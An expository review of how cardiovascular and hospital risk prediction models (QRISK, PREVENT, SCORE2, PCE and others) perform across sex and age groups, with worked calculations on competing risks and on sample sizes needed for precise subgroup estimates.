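A slope below 1 means that the risk estimates are too extreme, though their average may still be right. Kartoun and colleagues instead interpret it as a general tendency to overestimate risk. Their published slopes equal the logarithms of the paper's hazard ratios per standard deviation of the score, so they may be on a different scale from an ordinary calibration slope. The pattern across ages is therefore more reliable than the exact values.

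If the slopes are correct, their effect on treatment depends on where the threshold lies among a group's estimates. Suppose the PCE are right for white women in their forties with an estimate of 2%. With a slope of 0.58, an estimate of 7.5%, the threshold in this study, then means a real risk of about 4.3%. Women of this age with estimates from 7.5% to about 18% would be above the threshold although their real risk is below it. For women in their seventies, suppose the equations are right at 20%. With a slope of 0.47, an estimate of 10% then means a real risk of about 14.5%. Both figures are above 7.5%, so the slope changes few decisions in this group, even though it is worse than the slope for women in their forties.

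Sensitivity at the threshold differed greatly between the sexes. Among patients aged 65 to 74 who developed atrial fibrillation, the share with a CHARGE-AF estimate of 5% or more was 31 percentage points lower in women than in men. For the PCE at ages 50 to 59, the gap was 38 points. Kartoun and colleagues warn that the scores may miss more women at high risk.

However, the specificity of CHARGE-AF at 65 to 74 was also 33 points higher in women, as expected if women simply get lower estimates. Only an O/E ratio for each sex could show whether those estimates are too low. CHARGE-AF is more suspect than the PCE here because it leaves out sex. Women presumably get lower estimates from it through other predictors, such as height and weight.

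Explorys has no dates of death, so a patient who died of cancer stopped appearing in the records. Median follow-up for the ten-year PCE outcome was only 3.8 years. The missing deaths matter most in the oldest patients, for whom both scores performed worst.

### QRISK2 and Framingham by age

*Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) found that QRISK2, a model fitted to British records, did much better in British patients than an adapted version of the Framingham equation. NICE, the guideline body for England, had adapted this older US model. The study used records from 364 general practices, covering 2.08 million patients aged 30 to 84 without earlier cardiovascular disease. During follow-up, 42,224 women and 51,340 men had a first cardiovascular event.

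QRISK2 estimates agreed well with observed risk in both sexes and all age bands, apart from a small divergence between ages 75 and 85. The calibration slopes of its three versions ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. The Framingham equation overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points at every age from 35 to 74. In women, its estimates rose linearly with age while observed risk curved upwards, so its error changed with age.

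Overestimating men's risk by five percentage points puts every man with a real risk between 15% and 20% above the 20% treatment threshold then in use. Compared with the Framingham equation, QRISK2 had a net benefit equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 men without any more unnecessary treatment. In women, the Framingham equation at the 20% threshold was no better than treating nobody, and QRISK2 gained the equivalent of two more cases found per 1,000.

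Despite its size, the study has weaknesses. Only 14% of patients had ten years of follow-up. The cholesterol ratio was missing for 78%, so the researchers had to fill in plausible values. QRISK2 was also developed from the same kind of general practice records used to test it, so the test could not reveal events that doctors missed.

### Deaths from other causes

Older patients often die of other causes before having a heart attack or stroke. Collins and Altman calculated observed risk with the Kaplan-Meier method, which ends these patients' follow-up at death and assumes they would otherwise have had events at the same rate as the survivors. This gives the risk if nobody died of other causes. QRISK2 and its successor QRISK3 estimate the same risk, so comparing their predictions with Kaplan-Meier estimates cannot reveal that they overstate older patients' actual risk.

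A simple calculation shows the size of the error. Let a be the yearly rate of cardiovascular events and b the yearly rate of death from other causes, both constant. Then over ten years

risk if nobody died of other causes = 1 − exp(−10a)

actual risk = a/(a + b) × (1 − exp(−10(a + b)))

For a patient of 50 with a yearly event rate of a = 0.005 and a yearly rate of death from other causes of b = 0.003, the 10-year risk of the event is 4.9% if the model ignores those deaths and 4.8% if it accounts for them. For a patient of 80 with a = 0.03 and b = 0.05, the two risks are 25.9% and 20.7%. A model that ignored deaths from other causes would therefore have an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.80 for such patients, even if it had estimated the event rate perfectly.

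The evaluation method affects how accurate QRISK2 appears. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* compared its estimates with risks that allow for competing deaths. By this comparison, QRISK2 overestimated risk by 2.2 percentage points in people aged 65 and over and was accurate on average in younger people. Its accuracy varied at least as much by calendar period as by age. It underestimated risk by 3.2 points in 1998–2001 and overestimated it by 2.2 points in 2006–2010.

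Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, built a model with the same predictors as QRISK3 that allows for death from other causes. A second version, CRISK-CCI, adds a score for other illnesses. They tested all three models in 494,865 women and 473,392 men aged 25 to 84 from UK general practices. The c-statistics of QRISK3 were:

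| Age | Women (95% interval) | Men (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.863 (0.858–0.868) | 0.832 (0.827–0.836) |
| 25–44 | 0.765 (0.747–0.783) | 0.740 (0.727–0.753) |
| 45–64 | 0.708 (0.698–0.717) | 0.679 (0.672–0.686) |
| 65–74 | 0.641 (0.631–0.652) | 0.606 (0.596–0.615) |
| 75–84 | 0.613 (0.604–0.622) | 0.590 (0.580–0.601) |

Allowing for competing deaths barely changed this ranking. In women aged 75 to 84, the c-statistic was 0.613 with QRISK3 and 0.614 with CRISK. It did improve calibration. QRISK3 overestimated risk in older people and in those with several illnesses. CRISK overestimated it less, and CRISK-CCI was close to accurate in older women. In men, however, adding the illness score lowered the overall c-statistic from 0.833 to 0.819. The new models had an advantage because Livingstone and colleagues built and tested them on random parts of the same database.

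Many older patients stay above the treatment threshold with either model, including the 80-year-old in the example above, who is far above the 10% threshold for statins in England. An overestimate of 2.2 points changes the recommendation only for people with estimates between 10% and about 12%. Still, fewer people overall qualified for treatment under CRISK-CCI. Those who moved to a higher risk category were younger and more likely to smoke, so using CRISK-CCI would shift some treatment from older to younger patients.

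Ahmed, Ambler and colleagues also conclude in *Stroke risk in older British men* that the treatment threshold determines whether competing deaths limit a model's usefulness. QRISK3 remained fairly well calibrated for strokes in men with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use, but it was poor at ranking them by risk.

### PREVENT and SCORE2

SCORE2, the model the European Society of Cardiology recommends, and PREVENT both account for deaths from other causes. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, tested them alongside QRISK3 in 170,613 women and 132,057 men from UK Biobank. The table shows each model's result for the outcome it was designed to predict, with event counts calculated from the published percentages.

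| Model | Women with an event | c-statistic, women | Men with an event | c-statistic, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT | 1.9% (about 3,200) | 0.743 | 4.2% (about 5,500) | 0.687 |
| SCORE2 | 1.6% (about 2,600) | 0.733 | 3.7% (about 4,800) | 0.688 |
| QRISK3 | 4.2% (about 7,200) | 0.724 | 8.5% (about 11,200) | 0.695 |

The published intervals are implausibly narrow. For PREVENT in women, the interval is 0.7431 to 0.7436, but a standard formula with 3,200 events gives roughly 0.736 to 0.750. Even with the wider intervals, the gap between women and men is far too large to be due to chance.

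All three models overestimated risk in both sexes, SCORE2 only slightly, and calibration worsened with age. Competing deaths cannot explain this for PREVENT and SCORE2, because both the models and the observed risks account for them. A more likely reason is that UK Biobank volunteers, who were only 5.4% of the people invited, are healthier than the general population. The overestimation could change treatment decisions, because people with average risk factors reach the US threshold for blood pressure drugs in their sixties, the oldest ages in this cohort.

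Whether a model overestimated or underestimated risk also depended on which diagnoses counted as events. QRISK3's outcome definition includes more than twice as many events as PREVENT's in the same people. Measured against QRISK3's broader outcome, SCORE2 underestimated risk, especially after age 60, and PREVENT came close to the observed risk in women under 55. A claim that a model overestimates risk in older women is therefore hard to interpret without the outcome definition.

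Other cohorts give different results for PREVENT. In its original validation, which included 54,365 women and 50,489 men with events, the calibration slopes were 1.03 in women and 0.95 in men. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared PREVENT with the PCE in 298,276 US patients aged 40 to 79. The PCE slopes were well below 1 in every ethnic group, while the PREVENT slopes were close to 1. This suggests that PREVENT corrects much of the older equations' error in US patients, though the comparison did not report results by sex or age.

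In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, PREVENT underestimated risk by 29% for Chinese men. If the error is the same at all levels of risk, a man with an estimate of 3.9% has a real risk of 5%, the level at which the US guideline recommends lipid-lowering drugs. Men with estimates from 3.9% to 5% would miss that recommendation. Hardly any women would, because PREVENT underestimated their risk by only 3%, with an interval from a 6% overestimate to a 13% underestimate.

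*Prediction of cardiovascular disease risk in women* tested PREVENT in 3,983 women. PREVENT was accurate in women under 55 but underestimated risk in the higher-risk women aged 55 to 79, the opposite of the UK Biobank result. Only 419 of the women were 65 or over. If their risk were 15%, they would have about 63 events, too few to outweigh the result from the larger UK Biobank cohort. The results may also differ because the two populations do.

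### Hospital models

Two models use records from the same Boston hospital. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, predicted death in hospital within 30 days from data collected in the first six hours of intensive care. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, predicted whether doctors would admit an emergency patient, using data from the first two hours. Both teams tested their models on patients left out of the training data. The numbers of deaths below come from the published rates.

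| Model and group | Patients | Events | c-statistic (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 18–49 | 1,968 | 114 | 0.955 (0.942–0.968) |
| Intensive care, 50–64 | 2,842 | 253 | 0.901 (0.881–0.918) |
| Intensive care, 65–79 | 3,156 | 360 | 0.878 (0.860–0.895) |
| Intensive care, 80 and over | 1,840 | 315 | 0.853 (0.829–0.875) |
| Intensive care, women | 4,251 | 472 | 0.890 (0.875–0.904) |
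| Intensive care, men | 5,555 | 567 | 0.903 (0.890–0.914) |
| Emergency, under 65 | 49,124 | 15,451 | 0.815 (0.810–0.819) |
| Emergency, 65 and over | 28,357 | 15,937 | 0.809 (0.804–0.814) |
| Emergency, women | 42,150 | 16,186 | 0.818 (0.813–0.822) |
| Emergency, men | 35,331 | 15,202 | 0.815 (0.810–0.820) |

In intensive care, the model's c-statistic, which measures how well it separates patients who die from those who survive, fell from 0.95 in the youngest patients to 0.85 in those aged 80 and over. The average predicted risk of death was still within half a percentage point of the observed death rate in every age band. No treatment depends on the model yet, so whether the weaker separation in older patients affects care is unknown.

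A model can be accurate on average but wrong for high-risk patients. When Ismukhamedova and colleagues applied the model to three other hospital databases, the average estimates were within two points of the death rates, but the model overestimated risk by up to 17 points in the highest-risk tenth of patients. The outcome also excludes deaths after discharge, so a patient who dies a week after leaving hospital counts as a survivor. If such deaths are more common in the very old, the results for them are less trustworthy.

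The emergency model ranked patients about equally well in both age groups, but applying the same threshold to both gave different results. At a threshold of 35% estimated probability, sensitivity was 75% for patients under 65 and 87% for those 65 and older, and the false-positive rates were 32% and 44%. Patient mix could account for most of these differences, because doctors admitted 31% of the younger patients and 56% of the older ones.

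Şakiroğlu and Çolak nearly equalised the error rates by using thresholds of 27% for younger patients and 48% for older ones. A 50-year-old with a 30% chance of admission would then be above the threshold for their age group, while a 70-year-old with a 45% chance would be below theirs. That is hard to justify if the purpose is to reserve beds for the patients most likely to need them. Admission is also a doctor's decision, so if doctors admit older people more readily than their condition requires, the model will learn to predict those admissions and appear accurate.

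### Studies with little or no gap between women and men

Cardiovascular models usually rank risk more accurately among women than among men. Besides the British and UK Biobank results, Kastrati and colleagues cite a Canadian study of SCORE2 in 57,409 adults, with c-statistics of 0.74 in women and 0.69 in men. They suggest several reasons, including stronger effects of some risk factors in women and the exclusion of more men with early heart disease. In a Malaysian cohort, however, SCORE2 ranked risk more accurately among women only above age 50, and did better among men below that age.

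In the Canadian study, calibration was good in both sexes despite the gap in the c-statistic. In the Chinese data, the PCE risk estimates were too spread out to about the same degree in both sexes (calibration slope 0.66 in women and 0.65 in men), but on average they overestimated risk by much more in men.

The two hospital models perform almost equally well in women and men. In intensive care, the intervals for the two sexes overlapped, and the average predicted risks were within 0.3 percentage points of the death rates in both. In the emergency department, sensitivity at the common threshold was 80% in women and 82% in men, so that threshold hardly favours either sex.

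Some findings of no gap are less informative than they look. Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, report O/E ratios of 1.00 in both women and men, among 6,940 patients with 2,056 cardiovascular events. They calculated these ratios in the same patients they used to fit the model. Because the model has a term for sex, the result was automatic and doesn't show how well the model would predict risk for new patients of either sex.

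Collins and colleagues suspect that researchers mostly publish external validations with favourable results. Gaps may therefore be more common than they appear in the literature, particularly in models that few independent teams have tested.

### One ratio, several possible causes

Even a precise O/E ratio does not show why observed and expected events differ. If a model has a ratio of 0.80 in women over 75, the women may have died of other causes at the rates in the earlier example, or doctors may have missed one event in five. Alternatively, the model may give age too much weight, or many of the women may have started statins during follow-up.

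A simple calculation can sometimes show how much of a low ratio of observed to predicted events treatment could explain. Livingstone and colleagues assume that a statin prevents 25% of events. If a share s of patients who would otherwise have had events takes one throughout follow-up, the ratio falls from 1 to 1 − 0.25s. Reaching 0.80 takes s = 0.8, which is high but possible. The ratio of 0.65 for the PCE in Chinese men would require s = 1.4, but a share can't exceed 1, so statins alone can't explain it. Blood pressure drugs and a lower underlying risk could still contribute.

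The right response depends on the cause. If other deaths or a wrong weight for age produced the ratio, the model should give lower estimates. If treatment produced it, the estimates may be correct for untreated women, and lowering them could deny treatment to women who would benefit. If doctors missed events, lowering the estimates would fit the model to an undercount. Telling these causes apart requires data on deaths, prescriptions and independently checked diagnoses, broken down by sex and age.

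Validation studies also can't show whether a group would do better with different advice. Collins and Altman suggest that women and men probably need different thresholds, but their records only show outcomes under the care that patients received. Livingstone and colleagues estimate how many people must take a statin to prevent one event, but they assume the same 25% reduction for everyone. If statins work less well or cause more harm at 80 than at 60, correcting the risk estimates would still leave the treatment advice wrong for the older group.

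## How many patients are needed to build a model that is precise for each group

Most researchers who build a risk model have data on a few hundred or a few thousand patients, and one sex or age group is often a small share of them. For decades, researchers judged whether a dataset was large enough by a rule of thumb of ten events per predictor. Under this rule, a model with ten predictors needs 100 events, which means 1,000 patients if 10% of them have the event.

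In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) trace the events-per-predictor rule to a 1996 paper and cite later studies that arrived at anything from five to 20. No single number works, because the requirement also depends on how strongly the predictors relate to the outcome and to each other, and on how researchers fit the model. The rule also counts events across all patients, so a dataset can satisfy it with hardly any events among women.

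### Three criteria for the average patient

In 2019, the statistician Richard Riley and others proposed a calculation to replace the rule. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, summarise its three criteria:

- The estimate of the overall risk is precise, for example to within 5 percentage points.
- The model overfits only a little. The usual target is an expected calibration slope of 0.9 in new patients.
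- The model fits the development data only slightly better than it fits new patients. A common limit is a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With φ for the proportion of patients who have the event, the first criterion requires

n = (1.96/0.05)² × φ(1 − φ)

The second usually demands the most patients. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, give its formula as

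n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

where P is the number of predictor weights, S is the target slope and R² (the Cox-Snell version) measures how much the predictors explain. For a model of breast cancer recurrence with P = 6, R² = 0.14 and S = 0.9, the result is 355 patients.

The table compares this minimum with those for three other models. The breast cancer model comes from the second part of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which extends their work to outcomes that develop over time. The preeclampsia model comes from *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026).

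| Outcome | Predictor weights | Minimum patients | Events among them | Events per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot ulcer in people with diabetes | 3 | 453 | 27 | 9 |
| Acute kidney injury in intensive care | 9 | 511 | 89 | 10 |
| Recurrence of breast cancer | 6 | 355 | 126 | 21 |
| Complications of preeclampsia | 10 | 456 | 310 | 31 |

The first two models happen to match the old rule. The breast cancer model needs more events partly because its predictors rank patients less well (a c-statistic of 0.70, against 0.76 to 0.78 for the others), and weak predictors are harder to distinguish from noise. In preeclampsia, 68% of the women had complications, so the rule should be based on the number of women without complications, the smaller group, instead of the number with them.

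Weak predictors increase the number of patients needed, which matters when building a separate model for one age band, where the c-statistic is usually lower. Suppose a model has ten weights and 15% of patients have the event. The second formula gives roughly 550 patients if the c-statistic is 0.80. If it is 0.61, about what QRISK3 achieved in British women aged 75 to 84, the formula gives roughly 4,500 patients, or 68 events per weight.

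All three criteria apply to the population as a whole. The first is also easy to meet when events are rare. If the overall risk is 5%, 73 patients, about four of whom have the event, would be enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, but a margin of error as large as the risk itself is of little use.

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, show that risk estimates for individual patients can be much less stable than the average estimate for the population. They simulated patients with an overall risk of 50%, one real predictor and ten noise predictors, and built 1,000 models on different samples of the same size. With 100 patients per sample, 95% of the models had an average estimate between 42% and 58%, but the estimates for one patient with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%.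 With 385 patients, the number the first criterion requires here, the calibration curves were fairly stable, but the estimates for individual patients still varied widely.

### The information that one patient contributes

Riley and colleagues therefore calculate how precise the estimate for each kind of patient will be. The method predicts this precision before anyone fits a model. Let x be a patient's predictor values with a 1 in front for the intercept, and let β̂ be the estimated weights, including the intercept. The log-odds of risk, LP, equal xβ̂, so their variance is

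var(LP) = x var(β̂) x′

In a large sample of n patients, the variance of the weights is

var(β̂) = I⁻¹ / n

Here I is Fisher's unit information matrix, the average over all patients of p(1 − p) x′x, where p is a patient's risk. It measures the information that one patient contributes. Combining the two lines gives

var(LP) = x I⁻¹ x′ / n

The 95% uncertainty interval is LP ± 1.96 × √(x I⁻¹ x′ / n), which researchers then convert from log-odds to a risk. It shows how far the patient's estimate could move if the researchers built the same model on another sample of the same size. Because n appears only once, they can calculate I a single time and try out different sample sizes. They can also turn the formula round to find the sample size for a target variance v:

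n = x I⁻¹ x′ / v

The factor p(1 − p) explains why low-risk groups are so difficult to model precisely. It is 0.25 for a patient with a risk of 50%, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 1%. A patient with a risk of 1% therefore contributes about a fifth as much information as one with a risk of 5%, roughly in proportion to their chances of having an event.

To calculate I, researchers need the joint distribution of the main predictors, which they can take from an existing dataset, a pilot study or synthetic data. They also need a provisional model that links the predictors to risk. They can use an earlier model, or assume relative weights for the predictors and scale them to match a plausible overall risk and c-statistic.

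### A model built on 800 men and 200 women

Suppose that a dataset has 800 men and 200 women, that everyone's true risk is 5%, and that sex is the only predictor. A man has x = (1, 0) and a woman has x = (1, 1). The information matrix is 0.0475 times a matrix with the rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), and inverting it gives

x I⁻¹ x′ = 1/(0.8 × 0.0475) = 26.3 for a man

x I⁻¹ x′ = 1/(0.2 × 0.0475) = 105.3 for a woman

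| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Expected events | 40 | 10 |
| Variance of the log-odds | 0.026 | 0.105 |
| 95% uncertainty interval | 3.7% to 6.7% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Chance of an estimate above 7.5% | 0.4% | 9% |

The dataset has 50 events for one predictor, five times the old rule's minimum of 10. Even so, there is a 9% chance that the model will put women's risk above a treatment threshold of 7.5% when their true risk is 5%. The model gives all women the same estimate, so this error would affect every one of them.

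Narrowing the women's interval to between 4% and 6.2% would take about 1,480 women, with 74 events. If women remain a fifth of the dataset, that means 7,400 patients in total. For a group that makes up only 5% of the dataset, such as women over 75 in some cohorts, the total would be almost 30,000 patients. If the group's true risk is 1%, an interval of similar relative width, from 0.8% to 1.25%, takes about 7,650 patients in the group but nearly the same number of events (77).

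Researchers can also recruit a larger share of women instead of more patients overall. With 500 women and 500 men, the interval would be 3.4% to 7.3% for both. Riley and colleagues suggest oversampling small groups in this way. Since the sample then no longer resembles the population, they advise recalibrating the model's overall risk.

Adding predictors makes every group's estimates less precise. Multiplying each patient's x I⁻¹ x′ by p(1 − p) and averaging over all patients gives the number of weights in the model, including the intercept. In the example, the products are 1.25 for men and 5 for women, so the average is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. A model with ten weights has an average of 10, so its typical variance is five times that of the example for the same number of patients.

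### Leaving sex out, or giving each sex its own equation

If the researchers leave sex out of the model, all 1,000 patients contribute to one estimate, and the interval for everyone is 3.8% to 6.5%. This is much narrower than the women's interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. Leaving sex out does no harm as long as women and men have the same risk.

Now suppose the true risks are 5.5% in men and 3% in women. The model without sex still centres on 5%, and its interval of 3.8% to 6.5% lies entirely above the women's true risk. With sex in the model, the women's interval is almost twice as wide, at 1.4% to 6.5%, but it centres on their true risk.

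The squared error of an estimate, averaged over many samples, combines this bias with the variance. Let d be the difference in true risk between men and women. For women, the expected squared error is about

p(1 − p)/200 with sex in the model

(0.8d)² + p(1 − p)/1,000 without it

The two are equal when

d = √(p(1 − p) × (1/800 + 1/200))

With risks near 5%, the estimated difference between the sexes has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If the true difference is smaller than this, leaving sex out of the model gives more accurate estimates on average, for both men and women. With 10,000 patients and the same proportions of men and women, this threshold falls to 0.5 points, so the case for including sex is stronger in larger datasets.

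In practice, nobody knows d beforehand, and a sample of 1,000 patients gives an estimate that is only precise to within about 3.4 points either way. Imprecision can make the women's estimate too high or too low, but it decreases as data accumulate, while the bias from omitting sex remains. Shrinkage pulls the women's estimate part of the way towards the overall one, accepting some bias in return for less imprecision.

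Separate equations for women and men, as in PREVENT, require more patients for the same precision. Suppose that there are eight other predictors, with the same distribution in both sexes, and that women are again a fifth of the patients. If sex is a single term, the men's data also help estimate the other eight weights for women, and the average of p(1 − p) × x I⁻¹ x′ is 13 for women and 9.25 for men. With separate equations, these averages rise to 45 and 11.25. On the log-odds scale, the women's intervals become 86% wider and the men's only 10% wider. Nearly all the loss of precision is thus in the smaller group, even though separate equations may be meant to benefit it. PREVENT had millions of patients, so it could still estimate separate equations precisely.

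### How the threshold changes the number for foot ulcers

As with calibration errors, the width of an interval matters little when the interval is far from the threshold. Riley and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the risk of a foot ulcer within two years in people with diabetes. It has three yes-or-no predictors: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation.

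With the minimum of 453 patients, the intervals are 8 percentage points wide on average, with an average of 14 points in patients with a missing pulse and 6 points in the others. Patients with all three signs have a risk of 49%, with an interval from 28% to 70%. Their interval is so wide because they make up only 2.1% of the population, so the sample would contain about ten of them. (The paper's text gives this risk for patients without loss of feeling, but its equation gives 49% only for those with all three signs.) Making every interval at most 10 points wide would take 9,126 patients.

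The proposed threshold for preventive treatment, however, is about 6%. Patients with all three signs are above it whether their estimated risk is 28% or 70%. Patients with a true risk of 13% have only about a 5% chance of getting an estimate below the threshold. Riley and colleagues call this the probability of misclassification and conclude that 453 patients still seem enough for this decision.

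For patients whose true risk is 6.3%, the probability of misclassification is high and would stay high with any realistic sample size. However, a wrong decision does them little harm, because their risk is close to the treatment threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment nearly balance.

If the treatment were expensive or had serious side effects, the threshold might be 20%. Many patients with a risk of 13% could then be placed on the wrong side of the threshold. Narrowing their interval to 15 percentage points requires 1,224 patients, almost three times the minimum, even with the same model and population.

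A sex or age group needs the most data when its members' risks lie near the decision threshold. If the threshold is 7.5%, an interval from 0.5% to 2% for a 45-year-old woman's risk would not affect the decision, even though it is wide relative to her risk. An interval from 5% to 11% for a 68-year-old woman would affect it, because it spans the threshold.

### Kidney injury and small ethnic groups

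Riley and colleagues' second example uses records of 20,413 intensive care patients in Boston, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury. The model has nine predictors, including age and sex. Because earlier publications did not report usable weights, the researchers put the continuous predictors on a common scale and assumed equal weights for all nine.

| Patients used to build the model | Ethnicity in the model | Group | Average interval width (percentage points) | Average misclassification at a 10% threshold |
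|---|---|---|---|---|
| 511 | No | All | 17 | 13% |
| 20,413 | No | All | 2.7 | 2.2% |
| 795 | Yes | All | 17 | 11% |
| 795 | Yes | White | 13 | 10% |
| 795 | Yes | Black | 24 | 13% |
| 795 | Yes | Hispanic | 29 | 16% |
| 795 | Yes | Asian | 35 | 19% |

With the minimum of 511 patients, someone with a true risk of 20% would typically have an uncertainty interval from about 10% to 40%. With the full dataset, the intervals are on average less than 3 percentage points wide, which is more than precise enough for a 10% threshold.

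Only about 13 of the 511 patients would be Asian. Yet without ethnicity in the model, the average interval is 17 points wide for both Asian and White patients, because everyone's data contribute to the same nine weights. Adding ethnicity raises the minimum to 795 patients, of whom about 20 would be Asian, and makes Asian patients' intervals more than twice as wide as those of White patients. The average for all patients is 17 points, which doesn't reveal this difference because 72% of them are White.

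The calculation assumes that the provisional model is correct, so it measures only precision and would not reveal a bias like the one caused by leaving out sex. It therefore cannot show that the model without ethnicity is fairer. In the full dataset, which has 508 Asian patients, including ethnicity causes far less imprecision.

### Women and men, and women before and after menopause

In the third part of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to outcomes that are measurements instead of events. Their lung function model uses age, height and sex to predict how much air a child can forcefully breathe out, based on data from 654 children and teenagers in Boston. The average interval is 0.125 litres wide for boys and 0.122 litres wide for girls, and the average child breathes out 2.64 litres.

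The formula predicts this near-equality for a sample that is 51% male. It does not show that a model built on four times as many men as women would be equally precise for both. Because the outcome is a measurement, every child also contributes information, so the problem of rare events does not arise. Despite the similar averages, the widest interval was 0.309 litres among girls and 0.236 among boys. Getting every interval below 0.3 litres would take 694 children, compared with a minimum of 237 under the older criteria for such outcomes.

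The breast cancer example compares women before and after menopause, so it partly compares age groups. The model estimates the risk of recurrence within five years for women taking tamoxifen. Riley and colleagues based their calculation on 220 German patients with 78 recurrences, and set an illustrative risk threshold of 20% for considering chemotherapy.

With the minimum of 355 patients, the uncertainty intervals for predicted risk average 23 percentage points wide. At this sample size, women with a true risk of 30% or less, for whom the decision is least certain, have an average misclassification probability of 18%. Keeping their intervals within 20 percentage points requires about 920 patients, which lowers this probability to 12%.

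| With 920 patients | Before menopause | After menopause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 26% | 74% |
| Average interval width (percentage points) | 14 | 13 |
| Average error of the estimate (percentage points) | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Average misclassification at a 20% threshold | 5.9% | 3.0% |

Precision is similar before and after menopause, but misclassification is twice as common in women who have not reached it. This is probably because the assumed model gives these women a lower risk, which puts more of them near the threshold. Riley and colleagues consider the differences small and see no important concern about fairness. The comparison is uncertain, however, because only about 57 of the 220 German patients had not reached menopause.

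For outcomes that develop over time, the formula keeps the same form, but the variance is that of the log event rate. Each patient's contribution to I is then their event rate multiplied by their time in the study, which is their expected number of events. A group with only three years of follow-up therefore contributes much less than a similar group of the same size followed for much longer.

### What the calculation assumes

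The method relies on large-sample theory for regression without shrinkage. It works best when the model has few weights relative to the number of events, and it assumes that the estimates are right on average. Riley and colleagues therefore start from the three older criteria and then require individual estimates to be precise.

The results also depend on the provisional model and the assumed mix of patients. If researchers later try more predictors than they planned for, the real intervals will usually be wider. Some assumptions seem to matter little. The version of the calculation for outcomes over time assumes a constant event rate, which was not true of the breast cancer data, but a more flexible model gave an average interval width of 29.1 points instead of 28.6. In the lung function data, treating age, height and sex as unrelated left the average width unchanged at 0.124 litres. These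 are single examples, however, and Riley and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation under different assumptions.

An uncertainty interval covers only the error from building the model on a limited sample. It does not account for heart attacks that doctors missed in women, or for a dataset that leaves out frail older patients. It also does not describe how much outcomes vary among patients with the same estimate. Because of this variation, the range likely to contain one child's actual measurement in the lung function study was 1.634 litres wide with 654 children, and would still be 1.629 litres wide with 100 million.

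### Good on average, but not in every sample

A sample size that gives a calibration slope of 0.9 on average can still produce a bad model, because the slope varies between samples and researchers have only one. Pavlou and colleagues simulated this for an event risk of 10% and a c-statistic of 0.70. They counted a model as acceptable if its slope in new patients was between 0.85 and 1.15. When the sample size was chosen to give an average slope of 0.9, about 73% of models with 12 predictors were acceptable, compared with only 54% of models with four predictors.

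Models with few predictors do worse because the standard calculation requires fewer patients for them, and chance has more influence in a small sample. For 80% of the four-predictor models to be acceptable, Pavlou and colleagues needed 2.7 times the standard number of patients. With 18 or more predictors, the standard calculation and the 80% target gave similar sample sizes. The standard minimum is therefore least likely to be enough for a model with few predictors, even though such a model seems the cautious choice for a small group.

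The standard formula for limiting overfitting also underestimates how many patients are needed when a model ranks patients well. According to Pavlou and colleagues, the sample may have to be 20% larger than the formula suggests at a c-statistic of 0.80, 50% larger at 0.85 and twice as large at 0.90. Many cardiovascular models that cover a wide age range have a c-statistic close to 0.80.

In data on 16,679 heart valve operations, where 7% of the patients died in hospital, their calculation for a model with 11 predictors gave a required sample size of 2,740 patients instead of 2,250. When they drew repeated samples of these sizes from the real records, the calibration slopes were in line with the calculation. Shrinkage brought the average slope closer to 1 but made the slope vary more between samples, so they advise against using shrinkage as a reason to collect less data.

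### Simulation, and why flexible methods need more data

The formulas do not cover machine learning methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. For these, Riley, Whittle and colleagues propose simulating the whole study. Researchers specify a reference model, draw a sample of the planned size, build a model with their intended method, and test it on at least 100,000 simulated patients. They repeat this about 1,000 times and record how the results vary overall and within any group of interest.

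In the preeclampsia example with 456 patients, the methods gave very different results:

| Method | c-statistic | Calibration slope | Average interval width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.76 | 1.00 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.89 | 25 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.72 | 1.63 | 21 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.69 | 0.62 | 52 |
| Gradient boosting, deep trees | 0.67 | 0.22 | 88 |

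Deep trees split patients into ever smaller subsets, so each estimate is based on few patients, and on even fewer in a group that is already small. Logistic regression uses all patients to estimate every weight.

The comparison favours regression, though, because the reference model was a logistic regression, so there were no complicated patterns for the trees to find. Where predictors interact with sex or age, a flexible method could learn the pattern, but only with enough events in each group.

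Even for regression, 456 patients gave only a 57% chance of a calibration slope between 0.85 and 1.15. With a form of shrinkage, the chance was 70%, and reaching 90% required about 1,000 patients. Riley and colleagues say that stable estimates for individuals and subgroups may require even more.

A target for net benefit can be met with a much smaller sample. With 75 patients, the regression model kept 88% of the reference model's net benefit at the 50% threshold. But treating every woman would also have achieved 88%, because most of them were above the threshold. A sample that looks sufficient by this measure may therefore produce a model with no more net benefit than treating everyone.

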